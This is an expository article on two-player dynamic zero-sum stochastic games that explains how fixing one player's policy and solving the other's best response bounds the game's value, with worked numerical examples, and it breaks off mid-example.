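# Bounding the value of a two-player dynamic zero-sum game by fixing one player's policy and solving the other's best response

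## Dynamic zero-sum games and their value

In a dynamic zero-sum game, two players act over several periods, their actions change the situation they face next, and whatever one wins, the other loses. Examples include pursuit and evasion, two-player poker, and the contest between a polluter and an inspector. Haugh and Wang (2014), in *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games*, also include planning problems in which a cautious planner treats nature as an opponent. The usual goal is to find the game's value, which is the payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to. For many games of practical size, nobody can compute it. A workable substitute is to fix one player's policy and solve for the other's best response. This gives a lower or upper bound on the value, depending on whose policy is fixed, and doing it once for each player gives both.

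Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

### The model

At any moment the game is in some state, which describes everything about the present situation that matters for what can happen next. The two players, A and B, both see the state. In state $s$, A picks an action $a$ and B picks an action $b$, each from a finite list. B then pays A the stage payoff $r(s,a,b)$, which may be negative, and the game moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a,b)$. Each action therefore affects both the current payoff and the probabilities of the next state. A tries to maximize the total of the stage payoffs, while B tries to minimize it.

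In a game with simultaneous actions, neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. In an alternating, or turn-based, game such as backgammon, only one player has a choice in each state. Formally, an alternating game is a simultaneous game in which the other player has only one available action in each state.

The horizon is the number of periods. If it is infinite, the total payoff may grow without limit, and the usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a payoff $t$ periods ahead by $\gamma^t$. Write $J(\pi_A,\pi_B)$ for the expected discounted total when A plays by the rule $\pi_A$ and B by the rule $\pi_B$:

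$$J(\pi_A,\pi_B)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big].$$

In Shapley's model, every pair of actions in every state had a positive probability of ending the game immediately, and there was no discount factor. Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, points out that the analysis is the same as with discounting, and one can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues to the next period.

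Haugh and Wang give an example small enough to solve by hand. It lasts two periods, without discounting, and has three states. Each state has its own small payoff matrix. A picks the top or the bottom row, B picks the left or the right column, and B pays A the entry where they meet:

| A's row and B's column | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Payoff in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top, left | 2 | 8 | −8 |
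| top, right | 1 | 15 | −10 |
| bottom, left | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| bottom, right | 8 | 12 | −11 |

Play starts in state 1. The first-period actions then decide the chance of moving to state 2, which is

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.7&0.55\\0.4&0.5\end{bmatrix},$$

and otherwise the game moves to state 3. State 2 is good for A and state 3 is mostly bad. A therefore faces a trade-off in the first period, because the bottom row pays more at once but makes state 2 less likely.

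### Policies

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives a player's action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation the player can face. A pure policy gives one definite action in each situation, while a mixed policy involves chance.

Matching pennies shows why a player may need to randomize. Players A and B each show heads or tails, and A wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If A always shows heads and B knows this, B shows tails and wins every time. If A tosses the coin, A breaks even on average whatever B does.

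A player can randomise by drawing a complete pure policy before play begins, or by drawing a fresh action at each move. Renault (2015), in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, notes that the choice doesn't matter. For every policy of either kind there is one of the other kind that produces the same probabilities over the course of play, against any opponent. (This is Kuhn's theorem.)

Policies also differ in the information they use. A history-dependent policy can depend on all states so far and all past actions of both players. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on how or when the game reached it. An intermediate class of policies depends on the current state and the time step, and these are the natural ones when the horizon is finite.

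Even in the two-period example, A has $2^9=512$ pure history-dependent policies, because by the second period A may have seen any of eight histories (four pairs of actions, each leading to two possible states). Only $2^3=8$ of these policies depend on the state alone.

### Lower and upper value

Suppose A must announce a policy first, and B then replies with full knowledge of it. The best A can do is the lower value,

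$$\underline{V}=\max_{\pi_A}\min_{\pi_B}J(\pi_A,\pi_B).$$

If B announces first and A replies, the result is the upper value,

$$\overline{V}=\min_{\pi_B}\max_{\pi_A}J(\pi_A,\pi_B).$$

The lower value is the most A can guarantee, and the upper value is the least B can hold A to. (Where no best policy exists, "max" means the least upper bound and "min" means the greatest lower bound; nothing below changes.) The notation here follows common usage. Haugh and Wang reverse the bars in their paper, putting the line under the min-max and over the max-min, and they call the payoffs "costs" although A is trying to maximise them.

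The lower value can never exceed the upper one. Take any policy $x$ for A and any policy $y$ for B. Against the worst possible reply, $x$ earns no more than it earns against $y$ in particular. And $x$ earns no more against $y$ than A's best reply to $y$ would:

$$\min_{\pi_B}J(x,\pi_B)\;\le\;J(x,y)\;\le\;\max_{\pi_A}J(\pi_A,y).$$

The left end depends only on $x$ and the right end only on $y$, so the inequality still holds after we take the supremum of the left end over A's choice of $x$ and the infimum of the right end over B's choice of $y$. These two values are $\underline{V}$ and $\overline{V}$, so $\underline{V} \le \overline{V}$. The argument requires no assumptions about states, discounting or finiteness.

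The lower and upper values can differ. In matching pennies with pure policies only, the lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1, since whoever announces their policy first loses. If the players may randomise, both values are 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, with randomisation, the two values are equal in every one-shot zero-sum game with finitely many actions, so every payoff matrix $M$ has a value, written $\operatorname{val}[M]$. In some dynamic games, the two values differ even with randomisation. When they are equal, their common value is the value $V$ of the game.

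### Shapley's theorem and equation

Shapley's theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Every such game has a value from each starting state, and each player has a stationary policy that attains it. A player can therefore choose actions from the current state alone and do just as well, even against an opponent who remembers all earlier play. Laraki and Sorin, in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games*, attribute this to both players learning each new state as it arrives, which lets them analyse the game one state at a time.

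The values of the different states satisfy the Shapley equation:

$$V(s)=\operatorname{val}\Big[\,r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Big]_{a,b}.$$

Each state has a matrix with one row for each action of A and one column for each action of B. Each entry is the stage payoff plus the continuation value, which is the discounted expected value of the next state. The value of the state is the value of this one-shot matrix game. For a finite horizon, the same equation holds, but the continuation value is calculated with one fewer period remaining, and the optimal policies depend on time as well as the state.

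The two-period example comes apart easily this way, working backwards. In state 2, A can guarantee 10 with the bottom row, and B can hold A to 10 with the left column, so the value there is 10. In state 3 the top row guarantees A at least −10 and the right column holds A to −10. Now go back to the first period. If A picks the top row and B the left column, A gets 2 at once, then 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, which comes to $2+7-3=6$. The same sum for the other three pairs gives

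$$\begin{bmatrix}6&2\\4&8\end{bmatrix}.$$

If each player had to choose a single row or column here, A could guarantee only 4 and B could hold A only to 6. If A instead picks each row half the time, A expects 5 against either column. If B picks the left column three quarters of the time, A expects 5 from either row, so the value of the game is 5.

Renault's proof of the finite-horizon equation proceeds the same way. A can guarantee the value of the matrix game by playing an optimal mix in it now and then playing optimally in the rest of the game. B can likewise hold A to that value, so neither player can guarantee a better result.

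With an infinite horizon there is no last period to start from, and $V$ appears on both sides of the equation. We can instead start with any guess for the values, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) explains why this works. If no entry of a matrix changes by more than $d$, the value of the matrix game changes by at most $d$. Two guesses that differ by at most $d$ therefore lead to new guesses that differ by at most $\gamma d$. The differences shrink towards zero, so the procedure converges to the same numbers from any starting guess, and those numbers are the values.

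Raghavan works through a case with $\gamma=0.5$ in which the only interesting state has value

$$v=\operatorname{val}\begin{bmatrix}3+0.5v&0\\0&1+0.5v\end{bmatrix}.$$

Starting from 0, the guesses are 0.75, 0.977, 1.043 and so on, increasing toward $(2\sqrt{13}-4)/3\approx 1.070$. This value is irrational although the game's data are all rational, so no finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can produce it. Even in a game this small, the iteration approaches the value without reaching it. By contrast, Raghavan lists alternating games among the classes in which rational data give rational values.

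Stationary policies may not be enough for optimal play when the players care about the long-run average payoff per period. The standard example is the Big Match, which Renault covers in detail. Each period, A stops or continues while B picks left or right. Stopping gives A a payoff of 1 in every period from then on if B picked left when A stopped, and 0 if B picked right. If A continues, A gets 0 for left and 1 for right, and they play again. The value is 1/2 for any known number of periods and for any discount factor.

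Suppose A needs a single policy that does well on average over every long enough horizon. No stationary policy guarantees A more than 0. If it stops with positive probability each period, B always picks right and A eventually stops at the wrong moment. If it never stops, B always picks left. A can get close to 1/2 by counting B's choices. Let $m$ be the number of times B has picked right minus the number of times B has picked left, and let A stop with probability $1/(m+M+1)^2$ for some fixed whole number $M$. In the long run this guarantees A $M/(2(M+1))$, or 0.45 for $M=9$. The payoff criterion therefore affects which policies are worth fixing.

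### The one-player case

Take away B's choices and what remains is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, payoffs and transition probabilities, as before, but only one person decides. The matrix in the Shapley equation shrinks to a single column, and the value of a one-column matrix is simply its largest entry. The equation becomes the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

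If the remaining player is B, the maximum becomes a minimum. The same shrinking argument shows that the equation has exactly one solution, and Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, uses it to prove that a pure stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. A single decision-maker doesn't need to randomize because there is no opponent to keep guessing. Solving an MDP with this equation, either backwards from the last period or by successive approximation, is called dynamic programming. All of this assumes that the player can see the state. If the player only receives signals about it, the problem becomes a partially observed MDP (POMDP), which is much harder.

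### Why exact solution breaks down

For a fixed discount factor, the main difficulty with Shapley's iteration is the size of each round, which solves one matrix game for every state. The number of rounds is manageable. With $\gamma=0.99$, fewer than 700 rounds cut the error of the first guess to a thousandth. But the number of states grows quickly because a state usually has several parts, and each combination of parts counts as a separate state. In a waste-inspection game that Haugh and Wang study, the state records where the polluter last dumped, where the inspector last looked, and whether the inspector caught the polluter. With ten sites, there are 110 states in which play continues, which a computer can handle easily. If each side has three teams, however, the last locations alone make a million combinations. Each side also has a thousand ways to place its teams every night, so one round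 means solving a million matrix games with a million entries each.

Recent rapid progress in theory doesn't remove this obstacle. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, solve alternating games with long-run average payoffs in polynomial time, provided the number of positions where chance moves stays fixed. They also report an October 2026 algorithm by the AI company OpenAI that doesn't need this condition. It determines which positions have a value of at least zero, in a time that grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For simultaneous games with long-run average payoffs, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, proved that approximating the value belongs to a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, though not necessarily find quickly.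 They describe a polynomial-time algorithm as a major open problem even for alternating games. All of these results measure time against the length of a description that lists every state, so even a polynomial-time algorithm doesn't help when that list is too long to write down.

One can still write down a plausible policy for each player, simulate the two against each other, and average the payoffs. As Haugh and Wang observe, this is generally easy, but it doesn't show how far the average is from the value. It also doesn't show whether the average is too high or too low. In the two-period example, suppose both players play optimally in the second period and B picks the left column in the first. A then earns 6 by playing the top row and 4 by playing the bottom row, while the value is 5.

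## Fixing one player's policy leaves a one-player problem

If one player's policy is a best response to the other's, meaning it does as well as possible against that policy, we know whether the resulting payoff is an upper or a lower bound on the game's value. Finding a best response is a simpler kind of problem than solving the game, because only one player still has decisions to make.

### Averaging over the fixed player's actions

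Suppose B commits to a stationary policy, and write $\sigma(b\mid s)$ for the probability that B plays action $b$ in state $s$. A knows these probabilities but not the action B will draw this period. For each of A's own actions, A can therefore work out an average stage payoff and an average chance of reaching each next state:

$$r^\sigma(s,a)=\sum_b\sigma(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b),\qquad p^\sigma(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b\sigma(b\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

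The averaged chances still add up to 1, because they are averages of lists that each add up to 1. Together with the original states, A's original actions and the original discount factor, they make an MDP, which Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, call the induced MDP. B's behaviour is now part of the game's randomness, just like the original transition probabilities. The Bellman equation is

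$$V^\sigma(s)=\max_a\Big[\,r^\sigma(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p^\sigma(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\sigma(s')\Big].$$

Compared with the Shapley equation, $\sigma$ has blended the columns of each state's matrix into one. The number of states stays the same.

If B plays the left column with probability 0.6 in the first period of the two-period game, the top row gives A $0.6\times2+0.4\times1=1.6$ on average and leads to state 2 with probability $0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.55=0.64$. The bottom row gives A 6.8 on average and leads to state 2 with probability 0.44. If B plays optimally in the second period, A's best replies earn 10 in state 2 and −10 in state 3. Including the second period, the top row is worth $1.6+6.4-3.6=4.4$ and the bottom row is worth $6.8+4.4-5.6=5.6$, so A's best response starts with the bottom row and earns 5.6.

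Haugh and Wang also allow the stage payoff to depend on the state the game moves to. Each payoff must then be multiplied by its transition probability before averaging over B's actions, since B's action affects both. A also sees B's action after each period, but this doesn't help, because A already knows $\sigma$ and B's next draw depends only on the next state. In an alternating game, the averaging matters only in the states where B moves, and it turns those moves into chance moves, like dice rolls in backgammon.

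Fixing A's policy works the same way. Write $\tau(a\mid s)$ for A's probabilities, average over A's actions instead of B's, and let B minimise:

$$V^\tau(s)=\min_b\Big[\,r^\tau(s,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p^\tau(s'\mid s,b)\,V^\tau(s')\Big].$$

Software that can only maximise can also solve this problem if we reverse the sign of every payoff. Grand-Clément (2026) does this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* for a planner who knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set and wants to be safe against the worst of them. With the planner's policy fixed, nature faces its own MDP, in which each action is a choice of transition probabilities.

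This version requires that nature can choose separately in each state. The requirement fails when a single unknown number, such as a machine's failure rate, governs several states. A state-by-state calculation would then let nature pick a high rate in one state and a low rate in another, and the answer could be worse for the planner than the result under any single rate that could occur. Ordinary dynamic games meet the requirement because a player's action in one state never restricts which actions they can take in another.

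If both policies are fixed, no decisions remain and the game becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states by chance alone. Solving a system of linear equations, one per state, gives the exact expected payoff, which simulating the two policies and averaging the payoffs would only estimate.

### Why a deterministic reply is enough

B's fixed policy may be random, but A's best reply doesn't have to be. As Grand-Clément explains, this is because the expected payoff is linear in A's action probabilities. If A plays action $a$ with probability $q(a)$, A's total is the average of the bracketed terms in the Bellman equation, weighted by $q$. This average can't exceed the largest term, so A does at least as well by always playing the action with that term. Being predictable doesn't hurt A, because $\sigma$ never changes in response.

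A doesn't gain from remembering the past either. Suppose A follows a history-dependent policy for one period and then stops, collecting $V^\sigma(s')$ as a lump sum in the next state $s'$. By the Bellman equation, the total is at most $V^\sigma(s)$. Repeating the argument shows that the payoffs from $n$ periods, plus a lump sum discounted by $\gamma^n$, are still at most $V^\sigma(s)$. As $n$ grows, the discounted lump sum goes to zero, so the history-dependent policy itself earns at most $V^\sigma(s)$. Playing the action with the largest bracket in every state earns exactly that from every starting state.

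So the search for a best response only needs to cover pure stationary policies or, with a finite horizon, pure policies that also depend on the period. In the two-period game, this reduces the number of candidates from 512 to eight.

*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (2013) notes that an MDP with long-run average payoffs also has an optimal policy based on the current state alone, and that linear programming finds one in polynomial time. B's replies to stationary policies in the Big Match likewise depended only on the current state.

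The argument depends on the payoff being linear. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) studies games that add a bonus to each player's payoff for being unpredictable, a common device in machine learning. Fixing one policy still leaves a one-player problem, but that problem has exactly one best response, which is random. Its payoff bounds the value of the game with the bonuses, which generally differs from the value of the original game.

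A best response is usually a poor policy to play. In the example above, A's best reply to B's mix was the bottom row. If A always played it, B could switch to the left column and hold A to 4, which is less than the game's value of 5. The best response is useful because it measures how much more than the game's value A can get against B's policy.

### Fixed policies with memory

The averaging so far assumed that B's action depends only on the current state. Suppose instead that the players repeat matching pennies, and B always shows the side that A did not show in the previous round. The game has a single state, but B's next action depends on A's last one, so a one-state MDP can't describe A's problem.

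Adding B's memory to the state fixes this. Here the enlarged MDP has two states, "A last showed heads" and "A last showed tails". A's best response is to switch sides every round, which matches B and wins every round from the second onwards.

In general, *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* represents a policy with finite memory as a small machine. It has a list of memory settings, a starting setting, a rule for updating the setting as play proceeds, and a rule that gives action probabilities for each combination of setting and game state. Write $u(m,s,a,b)$ for the new setting when the old setting is $m$, the state is $s$ and the players choose $a$ and $b$. The transition probabilities of A's MDP are then

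$$p^\sigma(s',m'\mid s,m,a)=\sum_{b:\;u(m,s,a,b)=m'}\sigma(b\mid s,m)\,p(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The MDP has one state for each pair $(s,m)$, so its number of states is the number of game states times the number of memory settings. In the waste-inspection game with ten sites, each of the 110 game states already records where the inspector looked last night. If the inspector's policy also depends on the site inspected two nights ago, there are ten memory settings and the polluter's MDP has 1,100 states. If the policy depends on the site from three nights ago as well, the MDP has 11,000 states.

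The size of the one-player problem depends heavily on how the policy's memory is represented. Zhu and Lin consider policies that depend on all the states and both players' actions over the last $K$ steps. If the game has $|S|$ states and the players have $|A|$ and $|B|$ actions, there are up to $(|S||A||B|)^K$ such records, each of which can be paired with any current state. For repeated matching pennies this is $4^K$, which passes a million at $K=10$. In the inspection game, a full record of just one step gives $110\times10\times10\times110$ combinations, about 1.2 million. Most of them are impossible, since the current state already records the last two locations. The inspector who remembers one extra site needs only 1,100 combinations.

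*Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) points out that a clock is another form of memory. Over $T$ periods, a clock multiplies the number of states by at most $T$. With an infinite horizon, the number of memory settings may have no limit. For example, fixing the policy for A in the Big Match that counts B's past choices gives B an MDP with a separate state for every whole number the count can reach.

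A's best response needs no more memory than B's policy has, because a pure stationary policy in the enlarged MDP depends only on the game state and B's memory. Zhu and Lin prove this by taking any reply with a longer memory, averaging its choices over everything that happened more than $K$ steps ago, and showing that the averaged reply earns the same payoff. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) credits a similar result for repeated games to William Press and Freeman Dyson, who showed in 2012 that a player with a longer memory scores no better than some policy with the shorter memory. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) confirms that the shorter-memory reply remains optimal even when the responder can remember everything. A may still need all of B's memory, as in the matching pennies example.

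All of this requires A to be able to track B's memory. If B updates it by a fixed rule from events that both players see, A can apply the same rule. If B secretly picks one of several policies before play starts, A can only guess from B's behaviour which one it picked, and A's problem becomes a POMDP.

### An upper bound from B's policy, a lower bound from A's

Fix any policy $\sigma$ for B, and let $U$ be what A's best response earns against it. A has an optimal policy $\pi_A^*$ for the full game, which earns at least $V$ against anything B might do, including $\sigma$. The best response to $\sigma$ earns at least as much as $\pi_A^*$ does:

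$$U=\max_{\pi_A}J(\pi_A,\sigma)\;\ge\;J(\pi_A^*,\sigma)\;\ge\;V.$$

Now fix any policy $\tau$ for A, and let $L$ be the payoff when B replies as well as possible. B's optimal policy $\pi_B^*$ holds A to at most $V$, and B's best response to $\tau$ holds A to no more than that:

$$L=\min_{\pi_B}J(\tau,\pi_B)\;\le\;J(\tau,\pi_B^*)\;\le\;V.$$

So $U$ is the guarantee of B's policy, since B never expects to pay more than $U$ while playing it. Likewise, $L$ is the guarantee of A's policy. Neither proof requires anyone to know $V$ or the optimal policies. They only have to exist. (In a game with no value, $U$ is still at least the upper value and $L$ is still at most the lower value.)

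The bound is valid however bad the fixed policy is. Suppose B knows nothing about the two-period game and tosses a fair coin to choose between the columns in every state. A's best response earns 11.5 in state 2, −4 in state 3 and 9.975 overall, so $U=9.975$, which is far above 5 but still a correct upper bound. If A instead tosses a fair coin to choose between the rows in every state, B's best response gives $L=4.225$, which happens to be quite a good lower bound.

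But the response must be fully optimal. If A had answered B's 0.6 mix with the top row, the result would have been 4.4, which is below the value and so can't be an upper bound. Leaving out the fixed policy's memory causes the same kind of error. In the matching pennies example, every pure policy that ignores the last round shows the same side each time and loses every round from the second onwards. Searching only among those policies would give a payoff of about −1 per round, when the value is 0 and the true best response earns about 1.

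The fixed policy also has to be legal in the original game. If B's rule depended on A's coin before A revealed it, B would win every round of matching pennies, and the computed $U$ would be −1 per round. B's policy guarantees that result only in a different game, where B sees A's coin before choosing.

### The two-period game

If both fixed policies play optimally in the second period, the first period again reduces to the matrix

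$$\begin{bmatrix}6&2\\4&8\end{bmatrix},$$

with value 5, whichever player is replying. The 0.6 mix for B, which gave $U=5.6$ above, is the one Haugh and Wang use.

For a lower bound, let A play the top row with probability 0.6 and the bottom row with probability 0.4. The left column then gives A $0.6\times6+0.4\times4=5.2$, and the right column gives $0.6\times2+0.4\times8=4.4$. B picks the right column, so $L=4.4$. The value therefore lies between 4.4 and 5.6.

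Other mixes are just as easy to check. If B plays left with probability $z$, the top row earns A $2+4z$ and the bottom row earns $8-4z$. If A plays top with probability $y$, the left column gives A $4+2y$ and the right column gives $8-6y$. Hence

$$U(z)=\max(2+4z,\;8-4z),\qquad L(y)=\min(4+2y,\;8-6y).$$

| Probability of left (for B) or top (for A) | $U$ with this mix for B | A's best reply | $L$ with this mix for A | B's best reply |
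|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | bottom | 4 | left |
| 0.25 | 7 | bottom | 4.5 | left |
| 0.5 | 6 | bottom | 5 | either |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | bottom | 4.4 | right |
| 0.75 | 5 | either | 3.5 | right |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | top | 2.6 | right |
| 1 | 6 | top | 2 | right |

The upper bound equals 5 only at $z=0.75$, and it rises by 0.04 for each percentage point that $z$ moves in either direction. A's guarantee falls by 0.06 if A plays the top row one percentage point too often, but by only 0.02 if A plays it one point too rarely. If A is unsure of the right mix, leaning towards the bottom row is safer.

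Mistakes in the second period also count, because the responder can steer towards them. Suppose B plays the optimal mix in the first period but mistakenly picks the right-hand column in state 2. A can then earn 15 there instead of 10. Without this mistake, both rows are worth 5 to A in the first period. With it, the top row is better because it leads to state 2 more often, and $U$ rises to about 8.3.

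If the fixed policy is pure, the best possible bounds are 4 and 6, from the first and last rows of the table. More computing time wouldn't tighten them, because the best responses are already exact.

In other games, fixing a pure policy can give a useless bound. In the waste-inspection game, the payoff is the number of nights the polluter stays in business, and the inspector has to catch the polluter two nights in a row to end the game. Haugh and Wang note that a polluter who knows a pure inspection policy can always dump somewhere else. The upper bound is then infinite.

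If the inspector picks one of the ten sites at random every night, the bound becomes finite. The inspector picks the right site with probability 0.1 and, in this version of the game, detects dumping there at least half the time, so the chance of a catch on any night is at least 0.05, whatever the polluter does. If the chance were exactly 0.05, the average wait for two catches in a row would be $1/0.05+1/0.05^2=420$ nights, so $U$ is at most 420.

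## The two bounds and the gap between them

Fixing a policy $\tau$ for A gives the lower bound $L$, and fixing a policy $\sigma$ for B gives the upper bound $U$. Together they enclose the value:

$$L\;\le\;V\;\le\;U.$$

The gap is the width of this interval, $U-L$. In the two-period game, where A plays the top row and B the left column, each with probability 0.6, $L=4.4$ and $U=5.6$, so the gap is 1.2. The midpoint is never more than half the gap away from $V$, so an estimate of 5 for this game's value is off by at most 0.6.

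### What a small gap guarantees

A policy's exploitability is the amount by which its guarantee falls short of $V$. For A's policy this is $V-L$ and for B's it is $U-V$. If we add them, $V$ cancels:

$$(V-L)+(U-V)=U-L.$$

We therefore know the total exploitability of the two policies without knowing the value. Neither policy's exploitability can be negative, so neither can exceed the total, which means each policy is within the gap of optimal. In the example, both exploitabilities are 0.6. Poker researchers usually report the average over the two seats, which is half the gap, so it's worth checking which convention a published figure follows.

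We can reach the same total from the payoff when the two policies play each other, $P=J(\tau,\sigma)$. In the example,

$$P=0.36\times6+0.24\times2+0.24\times4+0.16\times8=4.88.$$

$P$ can't be below $L$, because $L$ is the worst result that any opponent can inflict on A's policy, and it can't be above $U$, because $U$ is the best result that any policy can get against B's. If A switches to a best response while B's policy stays fixed, A gains $U-P=0.72$. If B switches instead, B saves $P-L=0.48$. These gains add up to 1.2, as the exploitabilities do, because $P$ cancels just as $V$ did. Machine-learning researchers call this sum NashConv. The individual gains still differ from the exploitabilities, which are both 0.6.

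A pair of policies is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. The pair in the example is a 0.72-equilibrium. Every pair is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with $\varepsilon$ equal to its gap, and the gap of an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is at most $2\varepsilon$.

Simulating the two policies estimates $P$, and the bounds limit how far $P$ can be from $V$. Because both lie between $L$ and $U$, they differ by at most the larger of the two gains. In the example, that limit is 0.72 and the actual difference is 0.12.

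### What the gap leaves open

Very different pairs can have the same gap. These three all have a gap of 1.2:

| A's probability of top | B's probability of left | $L$ | $U$ | A's exploitability | B's exploitability | Payoff of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 5 | 6.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 3.8 | 5 | 1.2 | 0 | 5 |

The value, 5, is in the middle of the interval in the first row, at the bottom in the second and at the top in the third. Without knowing $V$, we couldn't tell from $L$ and $U$ whether A's policy, B's policy or both made the interval wide. But we can combine bounds from different pairs, because $L$ depends only on A's policy and $U$ only on B's. The highest $L$ and the lowest $U$ in the table are both 5, so the value must be exactly 5.

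A guarantee also measures a policy only against B's best response. If B always picks the left column, A's 0.6 mix earns 5.2, while A's optimal mix earns 5. If B always picks the right column, A can earn 8 by always playing the bottom row, although that policy guarantees only 4. The optimal mix earns 5 against either column, so it gains nothing from B's mistakes in the first period. The policy with the best guarantee may therefore be the wrong choice if the aim is to beat weak opponents by as much as possible.

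### How much a greedy policy can lose

The policies we fix often come from an approximate value function, which is a guess $v(s)$ at the value of every state. A player puts the guesses into the Shapley equation as continuation values and plays an optimal mix of the resulting matrix game in each state. Such a policy is greedy with respect to $v$. If every guess is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the policy's guarantee falls short of the value by at most

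$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

from any starting state.

This follows from the Shapley equation and a property of matrix games: if no entry changes by more than some amount, neither does the value. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) also relies on this property. Let $D$ be the largest shortfall of A's greedy policy in any state. Replacing the true values with the guesses lowers the value of a state's matrix game by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. A's mix would guarantee the value of this new matrix if the next state were worth as much as the guess. But the policy's guarantee in the next state may be lower than the guess by up to $\varepsilon+D$, which lowers A's guarantee in the current state by up to another $\gamma(\varepsilon+D)$. Hence $D\le\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma(\varepsilon+D)$, and solving for $D$ gives the bound. The same argument applies to B. If both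 players are greedy with respect to the same guesses, the gap is therefore at most $4\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier for one player's loss is 198, so an error of 0.1 in the guesses allows a loss of 19.8. Actual losses can be much smaller. In the two-period game, Haugh and Wang use 8 and −8 as rough guesses for states 2 and 3, whose values are 10 and −10. There is no discounting and only the first-period choice relies on the guesses, so the same argument limits each player's loss to $2\varepsilon=4$. The first-period matrix becomes

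$$\begin{bmatrix}5.2&1.8\\4.4&8\end{bmatrix}.$$

A's greedy policy plays the top row with probability 0.514, and B's plays the left column with probability 0.886. If both players play optimally in the second period, $L=4.91$ and $U=5.54$. A therefore loses 0.09 and B 0.54, both far below 4.

We rarely know $\varepsilon$, but one round of Shapley's iteration bounds it. If the round changes no guess by more than $d$, every guess is within $d/(1-\gamma)$ of the true value. However, the round requires a pass over every state, and the resulting bound is still a worst case. When we can compute the best responses, $L$ and $U$ are much more informative.

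### Games without a value

If the lower and upper values differ, no choice of policies can close the gap, because

$$L\;\le\;\underline{V}\;\le\;\overline{V}\;\le\;U.$$

Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a simple one-period example in 1957. A picks a number $x$ and B picks a number $y$, both between 0 and 1. A loses 1 if $y$ is above $x$ by less than ½, and wins 1 if $y$ is below $x$ or above it by more than ½. The payoff is 0 if $y=x$ or $y=x+½$. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) describes this as a contest over two battlefields. Each player divides one unit of force between the battlefields, with A sending $x$ to the first and B sending $y$. B already has half a unit stationed at the second.

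*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) gives optimal policies for both players. A can pick 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. B's best replies are then 1 or any number strictly between 0 and ½, and all of them give A 1/3. B can pick ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which holds A to 3/7. Sion and Wolfe proved that neither player can do better, so the gap is always at least $3/7-1/3=2/21$, or about 0.095. The gap exists because both players want to be as close as possible to ½ while staying below it. No number below ½ is the closest, so a player who replies to an announced policy can always get closer.

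Replacing the interval with a grid of equally spaced numbers makes the game finite, so it must have a value, but that value can be misleading. Aspect and Ewerhart find that it is 2/5 if the grid has an even number of steps (at least four) and 3/7 if the number is odd (at least five). With an odd number of steps, small changes to the payoffs near the line $y=x+½$ can also make the value 2/5, 1/3 or 1/2, even though these changes disappear as the grid becomes finer. A value of 1/2 is above the upper value of the original game.

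Restricting only one player to the grid gives a valid bound for the original game. If only A is restricted, any policy A uses on the grid is also legal in the original game, and B can still reply with any number, so A's guarantee is a lower bound. For an even number of steps, *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* shows that this bound is exactly 1/3 and that restricting only B gives an upper bound of exactly 3/7.

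The same paper cites a theorem by Tijs that a zero-sum game has a value exactly when it has an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every positive $\varepsilon$. In the Sion–Wolfe game, the two players' gains from switching always add up to at least the gap of 2/21, so one of them can always gain at least 1/21. *All Games Have Equilibria* finds two equilibria by allowing a broader kind of randomising, which can put probability immediately below ½ without putting it on any particular number. Aspect and Ewerhart warn that expected payoffs may then depend on which player's choices are averaged first.

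### Players with different information

A game with finitely many actions can also lack a value if one side can't coordinate its own randomising. Suppose A is a team of two people who can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during play. The two teammates and B each show heads or tails simultaneously. The team gets 1 if the teammates match each other and B shows the opposite, and 0 otherwise.

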